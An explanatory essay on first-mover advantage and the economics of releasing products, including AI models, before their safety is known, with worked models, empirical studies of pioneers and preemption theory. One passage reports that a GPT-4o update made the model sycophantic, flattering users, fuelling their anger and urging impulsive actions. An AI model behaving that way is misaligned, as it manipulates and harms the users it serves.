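# First-mover advantage and the release of products before their safety is known

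## The choice between releasing now and testing first

A first-mover advantage is the extra market share or profit that a firm keeps because it released a product before its rivals. This gives firms a reason to hurry, but the dangers of a new kind of product may not appear until many people are using it. A firm that wants to be first therefore often has to decide whether to release a product before it knows whether the product is safe. Economists treat this as a problem of timing, in which the firm can either sell now and learn about the hazard from what happens to its customers, or test the product first and forgo the sales it would have made in the meantime.

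Samsung launched the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016, shortly before Apple's yearly iPhone release, and within weeks recalled it in ten markets because batteries were catching fire. Samsung blamed one of its two battery suppliers and handed out replacement phones with different batteries. Some of those also caught fire, and in October Samsung discontinued the phone. In *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission listed 96 American reports of overheating batteries, 13 of burns and 47 of property damage. CFJC Today reported in *Samsung* (2017) that the company expected the affair to cost at least $5.3 billion.

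It is harder to say whether competition with Apple caused the failure. Toh (2016), in *How Samsung Tripped on Quality Control in Its Rush to Beat Apple*, reported that since 2015 Samsung had moved its main phone launches forward by roughly a month. Jeff Fieldhack, an industry analyst, speculated to her that Samsung probably wanted to beat Apple by about a month and that testing might have suffered. Samsung's mobile chief, Koh Dong-jin, denied any rush, and the Note 7 came out only about a week earlier in the year than the 2015 model. It is also unclear how much a few more weeks of testing would have helped. The CPSC's figures amount to about one report of overheating for every 20,000 phones sold in the United States, and Samsung's investigators examined more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries to find the causes.

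Nobody has shown that Samsung knew about the defect in August 2016. It faced safety uncertainty, which means that nobody knows at release whether a product will cause serious harm. Selling a product with a known defect is a different case, which the law generally treats more harshly.

When a product causes harm, the firm that released it seldom pays for all the damage. The part it pays for is its liability, and the rest is external harm. For example, if a Samsung phone burns a customer's car and the customer has to pay for the damage, that damage is external harm. A firm that cares only about profit will consider its liability when it chooses a release date and ignore the external harm.

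People often call a release "premature" without saying what date would have been right. One possible benchmark is the date a sole seller would choose. Another is the date that would maximise the competing firms' joint profit; firms that release earlier than that hurt one another, whatever the effect on outsiders. A third is the date that is best for society, counting customers' gains and all the damage. This third date is not necessarily the latest, because a firm ignores some of the good its product does as well as some of the harm.

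### A model with one firm

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model the decision in a few lines of algebra. They had AI developers in mind, but note that the same reasoning applies to other new technologies such as autonomous vehicles. Most of their paper is about two competing firms, but they begin with a single firm. That case is useful because some behaviour that looks like the effect of a race also occurs without one.

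The firm has a finished product that it could sell for up to two periods. With probability λ the product is unsafe. A safe product earns 1 in each period it is on sale, so all other sums in the model are multiples of one period's profit. An unsafe product earns nothing and causes an accident in the period it is released, for which the firm pays L. The firm then withdraws the product, and the harm stops.

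The firm can use the first period to test the product instead of selling it. The test catches an unsafe product with probability β. It never flags a safe product, so a bad result proves that the product is unsafe, but a clean result only makes safety more likely. The firm gives the second period a weight of δ relative to the first, so the two periods count equally when δ = 1.

How encouraging is a clean result? Take λ = 0.55 and β = 0.9, and imagine 1,000 products of this sort. Of these, 550 are unsafe; the test catches 495 of them and misses 55. All 450 safe products pass. That makes 505 clean results, 55 of which belong to dangerous products, and so the chance that a product with a clean result is unsafe is 55/505, or about 0.11. In general:

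risk after a clean test = λ(1−β) / [(1−λ) + λ(1−β)] = λ(1−β) / (1−λβ)

The numerator is the probability that a product is unsafe and still passes the test, and the denominator is the probability that a product passes, whether it is safe or not. In the example, the test removes four-fifths of the risk. With a slightly worse test, where β = 0.8, 110 of the 560 products that pass are dangerous, so the remaining risk is about 0.20, nearly twice as high. Samsung's replacement phones carried this kind of remaining risk because the company had found one fault and overlooked another.

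### The two payoffs

Suppose that the firm releases at once. With probability 1−λ the product is safe, and earns 1 now and a further δ later. With probability λ it is unsafe, and the firm pays L once and leaves the market. On average the firm gets:

release now = (1−λ)(1+δ) − λL

If the firm tests first, it earns nothing in the first period. In the second period it earns 1 from a safe product, or pays L for an unsafe one that the test missed, which happens with probability λ(1−β). A product that fails the test never reaches the market, so it earns nothing and costs nothing. All this happens in the second period, so δ multiplies the whole:

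test first = δ[(1−λ) − λ(1−β)L]

If the bracket is negative, the firm drops the product even after a clean test and gets zero.

If an accident costs the firm one period's profit (L = 1), the periods count equally (δ = 1), and λ stays at 0.55, releasing now yields 0.45 × 2 − 0.55 = 0.35. Testing first with β = 0.9 yields 0.45 − 0.055 = 0.395, so the firm waits. With β = 0.8, testing first yields 0.45 − 0.11 = 0.34, so releasing now is slightly better.

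| Chance that the test catches an unsafe product (β) | Risk after a clean test | Release now | Test first | Better for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Test first |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.395 | Test first |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 | Release now |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.175 | Release now |

### Why a firm without rivals may release early

In this example, the firm sometimes releases now even though the product is more likely than not to be dangerous. Selling it untested for only one period would lose money on average, since (1−λ) − λL = −0.10.

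The firm accepts that loss because release also brings information. It sees whether there is an accident in the first period, and keeps selling only if there is none. If it sold in the second period regardless of what happened in the first, it would expect to lose 0.20 overall. Stopping after an accident spares it a second one, which saves λL = 0.55 and gives the earlier figure of −0.20 + 0.55 = 0.35.

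Testing also gives the firm information, but less than a release does, because the test misses some unsafe products. Choi and colleagues put the value of the information from testing at λβL, which is 0.495 with the better test (β = 0.9) and 0.44 with the worse one (β = 0.8). Testing first also avoids the first period's expected loss of 0.10, so releasing now is better for the firm only if the additional information from a release is worth more than that. The additional information is worth 0.055 with the better test, which is too little, and 0.11 with the worse one, which is just enough to favour releasing now. The firm breaks even between the two choices when the test catches about 82 per cent of unsafe products.

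When the risk is lower, the firm does better to release now, because it can expect a profit from the first period's sales alone. At L = 1, this holds whenever λ is below one half. If λ = 0.3, for example, releasing now yields 1.1, while testing first yields 0.7 even if the test is perfect. A firm with no competitors would therefore turn down a free and perfect test, because testing means a period without sales. I would not have guessed this from the usual discussions of races, which attribute early release to pressure from rivals.

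When the risk is high enough that λ exceeds two-thirds, releasing now loses money even after counting the value of the information gained, so the firm will release the product only after a sufficiently accurate test. At λ = 0.75 and β = 0.9, releasing now yields −0.25, while testing first yields 0.175. If the periods count equally and the test catches fewer than half of unsafe products, testing first is never the best choice, and the firm either releases at once or never does.

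Higher liability favours testing. If L doubles to 2 in the example with β = 0.8, releasing now yields −0.20 and testing first yields 0.23. However, the right level of liability for society also depends on what consumers gain from the product.

The firm's choice can also be far from the best one for society. Suppose again that L = 1 and β = 0.8, so that the firm narrowly prefers to release. Suppose also that a safe product gives consumers a benefit of 1 per period on top of the firm's profit, and that an unsafe one does damage of 5, of which the firm pays 1 and other people bear 4. Counting everyone, releasing now is worth −0.95 and testing first is worth 0.35, so the release is badly premature for society even though a sole seller would choose it.

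In April 2025, OpenAI went through something close to the theoretical model's first period when it updated GPT-4o, the AI model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It completed the rollout on a Friday, saw the problem clearly by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. OpenAI learned of the problem quickly, but through a very large experiment. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

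OpenAI has a general policy of learning from release, which it calls "iterative deployment". It argues in *How we think about safety and alignment* that experience with today's systems is the way to make the next ones safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is mostly sound, and the λL term expresses much the same idea. The argument's weakness is that the firm collects the information while its users may bear much of the harm. OpenAI also accepts that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, and mentions controlled settings and trusted users as alternatives.

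### Simplifications in the model

The value of releasing early depends heavily on the assumptions that harm shows at once and that withdrawal ends it. The GPT-4o update roughly fits both. The Note 7 fits less well, because customers had still not returned about 120,000 of the phones in January 2017, three months after Samsung dropped the model. Choi and colleagues note that the information from release is worth nothing to a firm that cannot withdraw its product at all. If the firm in the worked example could not withdraw, releasing now would lose 0.20 instead of earning 0.35.

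In the model, the firm also cannot repair a product that fails its test and must abandon it. A real manufacturer would usually try to fix the fault and sell the product later, which makes real tests more valuable than the model's. On the other hand, the model makes testing look better than it is by leaving out the expense of tests and the risk of false alarms, so that delay is the only drawback.

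The weight δ also needs care, because it multiplies the cost of a missed hazard as well as the profits. In the example with β = 0.9, raising δ to 2 makes the firm switch to releasing now, by 0.80 to 0.79. This seems strange, since a firm with more at stake in the future should be more willing to wait. Multiplying the cost is hard to justify if δ is large because the second period lasts longer. More years on the market bring more sales, but the firm would still withdraw the product after one accident. If that accident is counted only once, testing first wins again, by 0.845 to 0.80.

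The model also leaves out any option between a full release and none. Firms often prefer a staged release, in which a few users get the product first and more follow as evidence of its safety accumulates. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld general release of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others got access for defensive security work while the company developed safeguards it would need before offering such models widely. A staged release earns less than a full one and exposes fewer people to risk, but it can still reveal problems that a laboratory test would miss.

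## What being first to market is worth

A firm that releases a product early can win customers who would otherwise have gone to a competitor, which a sole seller cannot do. The gain depends on how many of those customers stay once the competitor has a product too. In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools taught that firms should try to be first because a pioneer could lock in its customers.

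Lieberman and Montgomery questioned this advice in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). They found three ways a pioneer might keep its lead: better technology, early control of scarce resources, and buyers' costs of switching to another seller. They later added network effects. Their *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) recommends suspicion of any claim about first-mover advantage that does not name a plausible mechanism.

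### Where the advantage can come from

Switching costs can help the first seller keep its customers. A company that adopts the first accounting program on the market trains its staff to use it and buys other software that works with it. A later program has to be enough better or cheaper to outweigh the cost of retraining staff and buying new compatible software. Some sellers create switching costs on purpose, as airlines do with frequent-flyer schemes. In AI, Choi and colleagues expect personal agents to have a similar effect, because a user who changes provider loses an assistant that has learned their habits.

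A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a messaging service does. The pioneer has the first chance to build a large user base, which then attracts more users. Going first is also risky. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* points out that a firm cannot easily predict what people will want from a new kind of platform, or change the platform after guessing wrong.

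A first mover can also gain an advantage from experience. A manufacturer's costs usually fall as it makes more of a product, so an early start can make it the cheapest producer. AI developers can also learn where a model fails from users' questions and corrections. Choi and colleagues describe a loop in which a better model draws more users, who supply more data for improving it. They cite the Portuguese competition authority, which thinks the data help most with unusual requests that a developer would not have anticipated. How long the advantage lasts depends on how much developers can still learn from more conversations and on whether rivals can get similar data elsewhere.

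A pioneer may also get hold of inputs that later firms need, for example by signing long contracts with the few available suppliers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) mention hardware, data and research talent as inputs that could become scarce in AI.

Reputation can help the pioneer because customers who have found that the first brand works would have to take a later one on trust. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one depends directly on safety, because customers will also know if the first brand injures people.

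The last mechanism is more specific to AI. Choi and colleagues, citing Korinek and Vipra (2025), explain that a laboratory with the best model can use it for programming and other research work, and so build the next model faster than its rivals. But it can do this without releasing the model, so it benefits from finishing first and has a reason to release early only if it needs the sales revenue or user data to keep going.

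Followers have advantages too. The pioneer pays to educate buyers and to find out which designs work, and later firms can use what it learned, including what it learned about safety. Lieberman and Montgomery cite Mansfield (1981), who found that imitators could copy patented innovations for about 65 per cent of the pioneer's costs, and that they copied 60 per cent of them within four years.

### How pioneers have fared

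Much of the early evidence in favour of pioneering came from PIMS, a database in which businesses reported on themselves. Pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of 29 per cent, roughly twice that of late entrants. But the database included only surviving businesses, so the average left out pioneers that had failed. Businesses also decided for themselves whether they were pioneers, and 52 per cent said they were. Some of these may have replaced a failed pioneer and honestly believed they were first.

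Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to avoid these problems by using books and magazines, many written while each market was forming. They examined about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell the product. They could work out how the pioneer had done in 36 of the categories. Seventeen of those pioneers (47 per cent) had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under the original brand name. The pioneers' average market share was 10 per cent when failed pioneers counted as zero, and 19 per cent among the survivors.

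Popular memory often differs from the old sources. Chux disposable nappies, for example, went on sale in 1950, eleven years before Pampers. Golder and Tellis also quote 1960s articles that praise Howard Johnson's, a pioneer of restaurant franchising, as the most fabulous success among restaurant chains, a description that would probably make a modern reader think of McDonald's.

| Group of firms | Failed | Average market share | Still the market leader |
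|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers, from historical records | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Early leaders, from historical records | 8% | 28% | 53% |
| Self-described pioneers in PIMS | No figure, as PIMS omits failures | 29% | Almost half |

The "early leaders" in the table are the firms that had the largest share when their market began to grow. They entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, or five years after it in markets that began after the Second World War. Comparing them with pioneers is unfair to the pioneers, because Golder and Tellis selected the early leaders for their success and did not count the many followers that never led a market. The comparison therefore doesn't show that firms should wait. However, Golder and Tellis also cite a consultancy's estimate that about a third of all new products fail, which suggests that pioneers do somewhat worse than average.

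The results also depend on how markets are defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower because 3M had sold a copying machine nine years before Xerox did. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copiers, which they consider a separate market. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that if each subcategory counts as a separate market, every leader can be called the pioneer of something and no evidence could count against the theory. I find their broad categories more useful for judging how long a lead lasts, since a customer in 1960 could have bought either machine to copy a letter.

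Market share may be the wrong measure of success. VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) reviewed 66 earlier tests, 54 of which supported a first-mover advantage, according to *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016). But they found that tests based on market share were far more likely to support one. UCLA Anderson Review reports that when VanderWerf and Mahon excluded those tests and allowed for other questionable design choices, they found no evidence of an advantage.

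Boulding and Christen (2003) looked at profits instead. In the PIMS data, pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Few managers plan a release around profits 14 years later, so this finding could give them a good reason to hurry. People often cite the study as evidence against pioneering, but it is only that over the very long run. Like all PIMS studies, it has the weakness of leaving out pioneers that failed early.

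Followers that overtake a pioneer tend to bring something new. In *Late Mover Advantage* (1998), Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi studied 13 brands in two categories of prescription drug, separating first-time purchases from repeat purchases. In both categories, an innovative latecomer had overtaken the pioneer. Its sales grew faster, more of its customers came back, and its success made the pioneer's marketing less effective. Latecomers without an innovation had fewer repeat purchases and less effective marketing than the pioneer. The study can explain how latecomers overtake pioneers, but not how often, because the pioneer lost its lead in both categories.

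### When a lead lasts

The models in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (Suarez and Lanzolla, 2007) suggest that a pioneer has the best chance of staying ahead when its market and technology both change slowly. Rapid market growth makes locking in the first customers less useful. If the number of users doubles every year, the original customers make up only an eighth of the total after three years, and followers can compete for all the others. New technology can also make a pioneer's experience worthless.

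Gomez and colleagues tested these ideas on 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European markets between 1998 and 2008. Fast market growth reduced the first operator's lead in market share, and the change from second- to third-generation networks reduced its lead in both market share and profitability. This is better evidence than most because the order in which the operators entered is clear and the researchers could follow the same firms over time.

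Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra (2002), in *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, compared 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower market shares and higher failure rates where later entrants could use much better technology. They also used data on buyers' tastes for 12 of the categories and found that pioneers did better where buyers wanted variety and worse where buyers cared more about quality.

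The effect of being first is hard to separate from the pioneer's abilities. A strong firm may be first because it is good at developing products, and then succeed for the same reason. Franco and colleagues (2009) found that technologically weak pioneers had poor survival rates. Lieberman now believes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He told UCLA Anderson Review that industry giants should usually follow quickly, but that a small start-up has no good option except to pioneer a market or a niche. If he is right, the firms with the most reason to hurry may often be those least able to pay for an accident.

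### How quickly AI models lose ground

All this suggests that a lead in AI is unlikely to last, because the market is growing fast, the technology changes several times a year and many buyers care most about quality. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides the best measurements, using sales on OpenRouter between 2024 and 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every major AI company and can switch models by changing one line of text.

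Zhang and colleagues followed 62 frontier models, which they defined as those in the top tenth for capability when they went on sale. They began measuring in each model's fourth week, to give buyers time to adopt it. Twelve weeks later, the median model had lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue. After 20 weeks it had lost three-quarters, and after a year about 96 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, reached a share of 18 per cent but had fallen below 1 per cent a year after its launch.

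Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developers' own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily buyers stay with the same company when they switch models. These estimates come from different versions of the calculation, so they need not sum to 100%. Price cuts had almost no effect.

The paper also offers a simple formula for the speed of the decline:

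yearly rate of decline = θ(1 − s)g

Here θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the model's own market share, and g is how much the best available models improve in a year. Zhang and colleagues measure capability in standard deviations across the models on sale. They estimate θ at 2.74, so a model one standard deviation better than another gets about 15 times its share, other things being equal. With g at 1.03 and s at 0.016, the formula gives a rate of 2.78. At that rate, an unchanged model would keep e^(−2.78), or about 6 per cent, of its share after a year. A separate calculation that uses neither θ nor g gives about 8 per cent.

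A frontier model loses market share much more slowly in some uses than in others. In programming, which accounts for half of the marketplace's classified traffic, its share halves in nine weeks. In role-play, this takes about seven months. In translation, Zhang and colleagues found no decline during the first year, perhaps because buyers were still adopting the models.

Buyers switch about as fast as one would expect from these figures. A new frontier model typically joins the ten most-used models in an application within a week of reaching the marketplace. Buyers then need time to test it on their own work, and half of the eventual shift takes about five and a half weeks.

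These results exaggerate the decline in two ways. First, a shrinking share of a growing market can still bring in plenty of money. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model that was still on sale at the end of the year earned only 8 per cent less than near its launch. If OpenRouter's revenue had grown only as fast as that of the largest AI developers, the fall would have been 67 to 78 per cent. Second, OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch. Its data don't cover large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly, or the AI companies' own consumer apps. Zhang and colleagues expect older models to lose traffic in those apps at least as fast, however, because the company usually changes the default model for everyone.

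AI companies keep their positions much longer than individual models do. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, with a share that ranged from a third to two-thirds. But its median frontier model came out one week after a rival's, so its long lead there seems to owe more to frequent, good releases than to being first.

Developers' leads evidently tend to shrink. Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 new releases that improved a developer's position relative to the top five, and found that the average gain fell from 0.51 standard deviations at first to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The rate of decline is uncertain, but the pattern counts against a powerful feedback loop in which user data, or the use of its own models in research, helps a leading company pull further ahead. A weaker loop could still exist, since a developer's overall position changes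 little from one half-year to the next. It would be hard to distinguish from the effects of money, computing power and skilled staff, which also help a company stay near the front.

### Why a weak advantage may still cause a race

If being first is worth little, companies may have no reason to take risks for it. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, acknowledge that AI may not have a first-mover advantage, and that companies would then be less likely to compete by neglecting safety. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic case, in which the advantage is at least moderate. Later evidence suggests they were right to concede that there may be no advantage, at least not a lasting one.

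One reply is that a firm chooses its release date according to what it expects to gain, so it may rush because it overestimates the value of being first. In the 1990s, internet companies and their investors rushed to be first without asking what would protect them from followers. Such a race might slow down if firms learned what being first is worth, and Askell and colleagues propose correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development.

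Hurrying can also be sensible for a firm that expects to fail. Golder and Tellis suggest that pioneers are attracted by a small chance of a very large profit. If an early release raises a firm's chance of winning a $100 billion market from 5 to 10 per cent, it is worth $5 billion to the firm on average, although nine times out of ten the firm will not win. Pioneers also have the market to themselves for a while, so even one that later disappears may have made good money first.

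I think the most convincing reply is that rapid decline makes waiting expensive. If a finished model's earnings would halve every twelve weeks because rivals keep improving, the first twelve weeks account for half of everything it could ever earn. A developer that spends those weeks on additional safety tests loses that half, and even a four-week delay costs about a fifth. The loss is smaller in a growing market, but if the market triples every year, a twelve-week delay still costs a little over a third. These figures assume that the developer does not improve the model while it waits. The loss occurs even without a lasting first-mover advantage, as long as rivals do not also wait.

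Askell and colleagues describe a perpetual race, in which firms try to stay ahead but there is no finish line. They expect the pressure to trade safety for speed to be greatest when the gap between firms is small, because a firm with a long lead has less reason to make that trade.

Even a short lead can substantially increase a developer's market share. Zhang and colleagues consider three equally good developers that each have 27 per cent of the market, with other models taking the rest. If one developer moves ahead by 0.3 standard deviations, which is about three and a half months of progress at the frontier, its share rises to 46 per cent. If it falls behind by the same amount, its share drops to 14 per cent.

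A temporary lead can also fund the next one. Lieberman and Montgomery give the example of Samsung, which was first to market with several generations of memory chips in a row. It earned high profits early in each generation, while it had few competitors, and spent them on developing the next. The same could happen in AI, where the final training run for a frontier model costs between $100 million and $1 billion. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, to cover this cost on its own, a model would need annualized sales of about $300 million to $3 billion by its fourth week. Developers spread some of the cost over several models, which makes the early weeks a little less critical.

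Contracts can make a short lead last longer, since a large company that has built a model into its systems and tested it will not want to repeat that work every twelve weeks. A lead might also help with recruitment if researchers prefer to work for whoever has the best model, though this argument is based more on plausibility than on data.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated two developers that decide each month whether to release a new model. When releases were cheap, each developer released four to six times a year, but a cartel maximising their joint profit would have had each release only three or four times. Some of the revenue a developer gains from a release is taken from its rival, so it adds nothing to their joint profit. The simulation does not include accidents, so competition makes the developers release more often even when there is no safety risk.

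## Releasing early to stop a rival from being first

Economists call it preemption when a firm releases a product early to get ahead of a rival. The standard theory comes from 1980s papers about companies adopting new production methods, where safety was not an issue. The theory also applies to products that become safer with further development, because a firm that shortens development leaves more of the hazard in place.

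Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, modelled two identical firms that can each adopt a cost-saving technology. The first to adopt earns extra profit at the other's expense, but adoption becomes cheaper with time, so each firm also has a reason to wait. Both firms commit to an adoption date at the start, and they end up with different dates. One adopts early and earns the extra profit, while the other has less to gain from adopting second and waits until adoption is cheap.

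The later firm would gain little by moving its date to just before the leader's. The leader has committed to its date and will adopt a moment afterwards anyway, so the later firm would pay the high early price for a very short lead.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, let the firms watch each other and react. A firm now profits from adopting just before the planned leader, because once the planned leader sees it has lost the lead, it no longer has a reason to adopt at the high early price. It delays, which gives its rival a long lead. The planned leader can foresee this, so it plans an earlier date, and its rival then has a reason to go earlier still. The first adoption keeps moving earlier until adopting too soon has used up the whole gain from being first, and leading is worth no more than following.

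Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception. Both firms may wait for the late date that suits them best if the gain from going first is small enough, for example because the rival would follow quickly. A firm therefore has less reason to hurry if its competitor has a finished product ready than if the competitor needs another year.

### A worked example

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this theory to AI developers. The preprint is labeled "Preliminary and incomplete", and one of its main claims is wrong, but its functions are simple enough to show how preemption works. A product developed for t years has a quality of 1 − e^(−t), which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. A higher-quality product is both more useful and less harmful. Everyone knows the quality at release, so there is no uncertainty about safety yet.

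With a discount rate of 0.1 a year, the whole market is worth the following to a firm that releases at time t:

value(t) = e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t))

The first factor shrinks as the firm waits, and the second grows. A sole seller releases after 2.40 years, when the two factors multiplied together are largest. The quality is then 0.91 and the value is 0.715.

Now suppose there are two firms, and the leader gets a share α = 0.7 of the market because of switching costs or one of the other mechanisms in the previous section. Once the leader has released, the follower has nothing left to preempt, so it waits as long as a sole seller would. It releases at 2.40 and earns 0.3 × 0.715 = 0.215, no matter how early the leader released. The leader earns 0.7 times the value at its own release date.

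| Leader's release date (years) | Quality of leader's product | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.501 | 0.215 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.400 | 0.215 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.262 | 0.215 |
| 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.124 | 0.215 |

If the leader plans to release at 2.40, it expects more than twice as much as the follower, and the follower would gladly release a little sooner to take its place. The same is true at 1.00 and at 0.50. It stops being true at about 0.38, where the two payoffs are equal:

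α × value(t) = (1 − α) × value(2.40)

A firm that released at 0.20 would have done better to follow. The race therefore brings the first release forward by about two years, and the product comes out with roughly a third of the quality it could have had.

If both firms had waited until 2.40 and split the market equally, each would have earned 0.358 instead of 0.215. The release at 0.38 is earlier than both the date a sole seller would choose and the date that would maximise joint profit, which are the same here. The firms cannot solve the problem just by promising to wait, because either could raise its payoff from 0.358 to about 0.50 by releasing just before the other.

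In Qi's example, the best release date for society, counting harm to outsiders, is 2.64. Preemption accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between that date and 0.38, and the firms' indifference to external harm accounts for the rest. This proportion depends on how harmful Qi assumes a poor product to be. A more dangerous product would make society's best date later without changing the firms' dates.

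### How large the advantage has to be

The date of the first release depends heavily on the leader's share:

| Leader's share (α) | First release (years) | Quality at first release | Joint profit lost through the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.40 | 0.91 | None |
| 0.51 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 2% |
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 80% |

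The row for 0.51 is the most surprising, because an advantage of only 51 to 49 brings the first release forward by almost nine months. This happens because the value of the market changes very little around the sole seller's best date. A firm that releases somewhat early loses almost none of that value, so even a slightly larger share makes an early release worthwhile.

The firms lose only 2 per cent of their joint profit in this case, but outsiders may lose much more. Qi measures harm by the square of the shortfall in quality, and by that measure the leader's product is more than four times as harmful at 1.67 as at 2.40. A weak first-mover advantage could therefore cause considerable harm without costing the firms enough to make them try to avoid it.

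Qi's preprint wrongly concludes that both firms release together at 0.38. If they did, they would split the market and earn about 0.153 each, and either could earn 0.215 by waiting until 2.40 instead. Qi's own calculation of the date 0.38 assumes that the follower waits until then. The correct result is one release at 0.38 and another two years later. Qi also cites AI models released within days of each other as confirmation of the theory, but such clusters count against the corrected version.

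The example also unrealistically assumes that products don't change after release. Its leader keeps 70 per cent of the market with a quality of 0.32, even after a rival releases a product with a quality of 0.91. AI buyers would probably leave, since Zhang and colleagues found that they move quickly to better models. If customers switch readily, releasing second becomes more attractive and the first release comes later. But a real firm can improve its product after release, which makes releasing early more attractive. The example's release dates are therefore less reliable than the direction of the effect it shows.

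### More than two firms

For more than two firms, Qi keeps the leader's share at 70 per cent and divides the rest equally among the followers. Adding a third firm halves each follower's share and moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.17. A fourth firm moves it to 0.11. Qi concludes that products would be safer in a market with fewer AI developers, and that competition policy may therefore conflict with safety.

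That conclusion depends on the leader's share staying at 70 per cent however many rivals there are. In this model, the ratio of the leader's share to each follower's share determines the release date. If the leader always gets twice as much as each follower, the first release comes at 0.47 whether there are two firms or ten. Newcomers need not make the race worse if they take customers from the leader as well as from the followers. Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that their equal-payoff result for two firms does not hold in general for more than two.

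### When firms cannot see each other's progress

The discussion so far has assumed that each firm knows exactly how far its rival has got, but most developers try to keep their progress secret. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) examines two competitors whose innovations improve in random steps that only the owner can see. Continuing costs money, and the first to stop and file for a patent gains at the other's expense.

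In equilibrium, each firm sets a standard and files as soon as its innovation exceeds it. The standard falls over time. The longer a firm hears nothing from its rival, the more it worries that the rival is about to file, so it settles for a less developed innovation.

Even so, firms generally wait longer when progress is secret than when it is public. When a firm can see that its rival is nearly ready, it wants to move just before, and the rival foresees this and moves sooner. Secrecy disrupts this because neither firm knows when the other will be ready. When each firm's payoff depends only on its own innovation, the firms still file for patents earlier than would maximise their joint profit, but secrecy reduces the gap. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that firms may patent smaller advances if their results are likely to leak. By the same reasoning, news that a rival's product is almost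 finished could hasten a release.

Qi's functions illustrate how much secrecy could matter. Suppose that whoever releases first wins the entire market. If progress is public, any chance of leading is better than following, so the first release comes at the very start, when the product is worthless. If progress is secret, suppose a firm knows only that a rival might release at any time, with a chance of about 39 per cent in any one year. The firm's chance of still being first shrinks steadily, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Its best choice is to release after 0.98 years with a quality of 0.63. With two such rivals, it releases after 0.65 years with a quality of 0.48.

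This calculation treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, although in reality they would be hurrying for the same reason. It still shows why additional competitors are more likely to matter when progress is hidden, because each one raises the chance that somebody is about to release.

Sometimes a firm does not know whether it has a rival. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012) modeled competitors that enter at secret times and reveal themselves only by moving. They also found that private information tends to reduce the profit that firms lose by racing. In their model, the pressure on a firm can rise in some periods and fall in others.

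Making progress public can sometimes reduce haste. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can sometimes drive everyone else out of a race. This happens when the firms behind cannot leapfrog the leader and can see that continuing would be pointless, which lets the leader take its time. Whether openness speeds up or slows down a race therefore depends partly on how easily a firm that has fallen behind can still win.

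### Races to publish protein structures

This theory is difficult to test on commercial products because good measures of a product's quality at release are rare and firms seldom reveal how long they worked on it. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found both kinds of information in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing crystals of the protein, exposing them to X-rays and building a model that fits the resulting pattern. More time can produce better crystals and a better model, but another team may publish the same structure first and take much of the credit.

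Hill and Stein model a hidden race of this kind. Their model builds on Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in which researchers improve an idea by letting it mature but risk losing it to a competitor. Hill and Stein added the choice of whether to start a project. An important protein attracts more teams, so each team expects more competition and hurries. Importance alone does not cause haste in the model, because it raises the reward for careful work as much as the loss from delay. If teams turn out to produce worse structures for important proteins, competition is a likely explanation.

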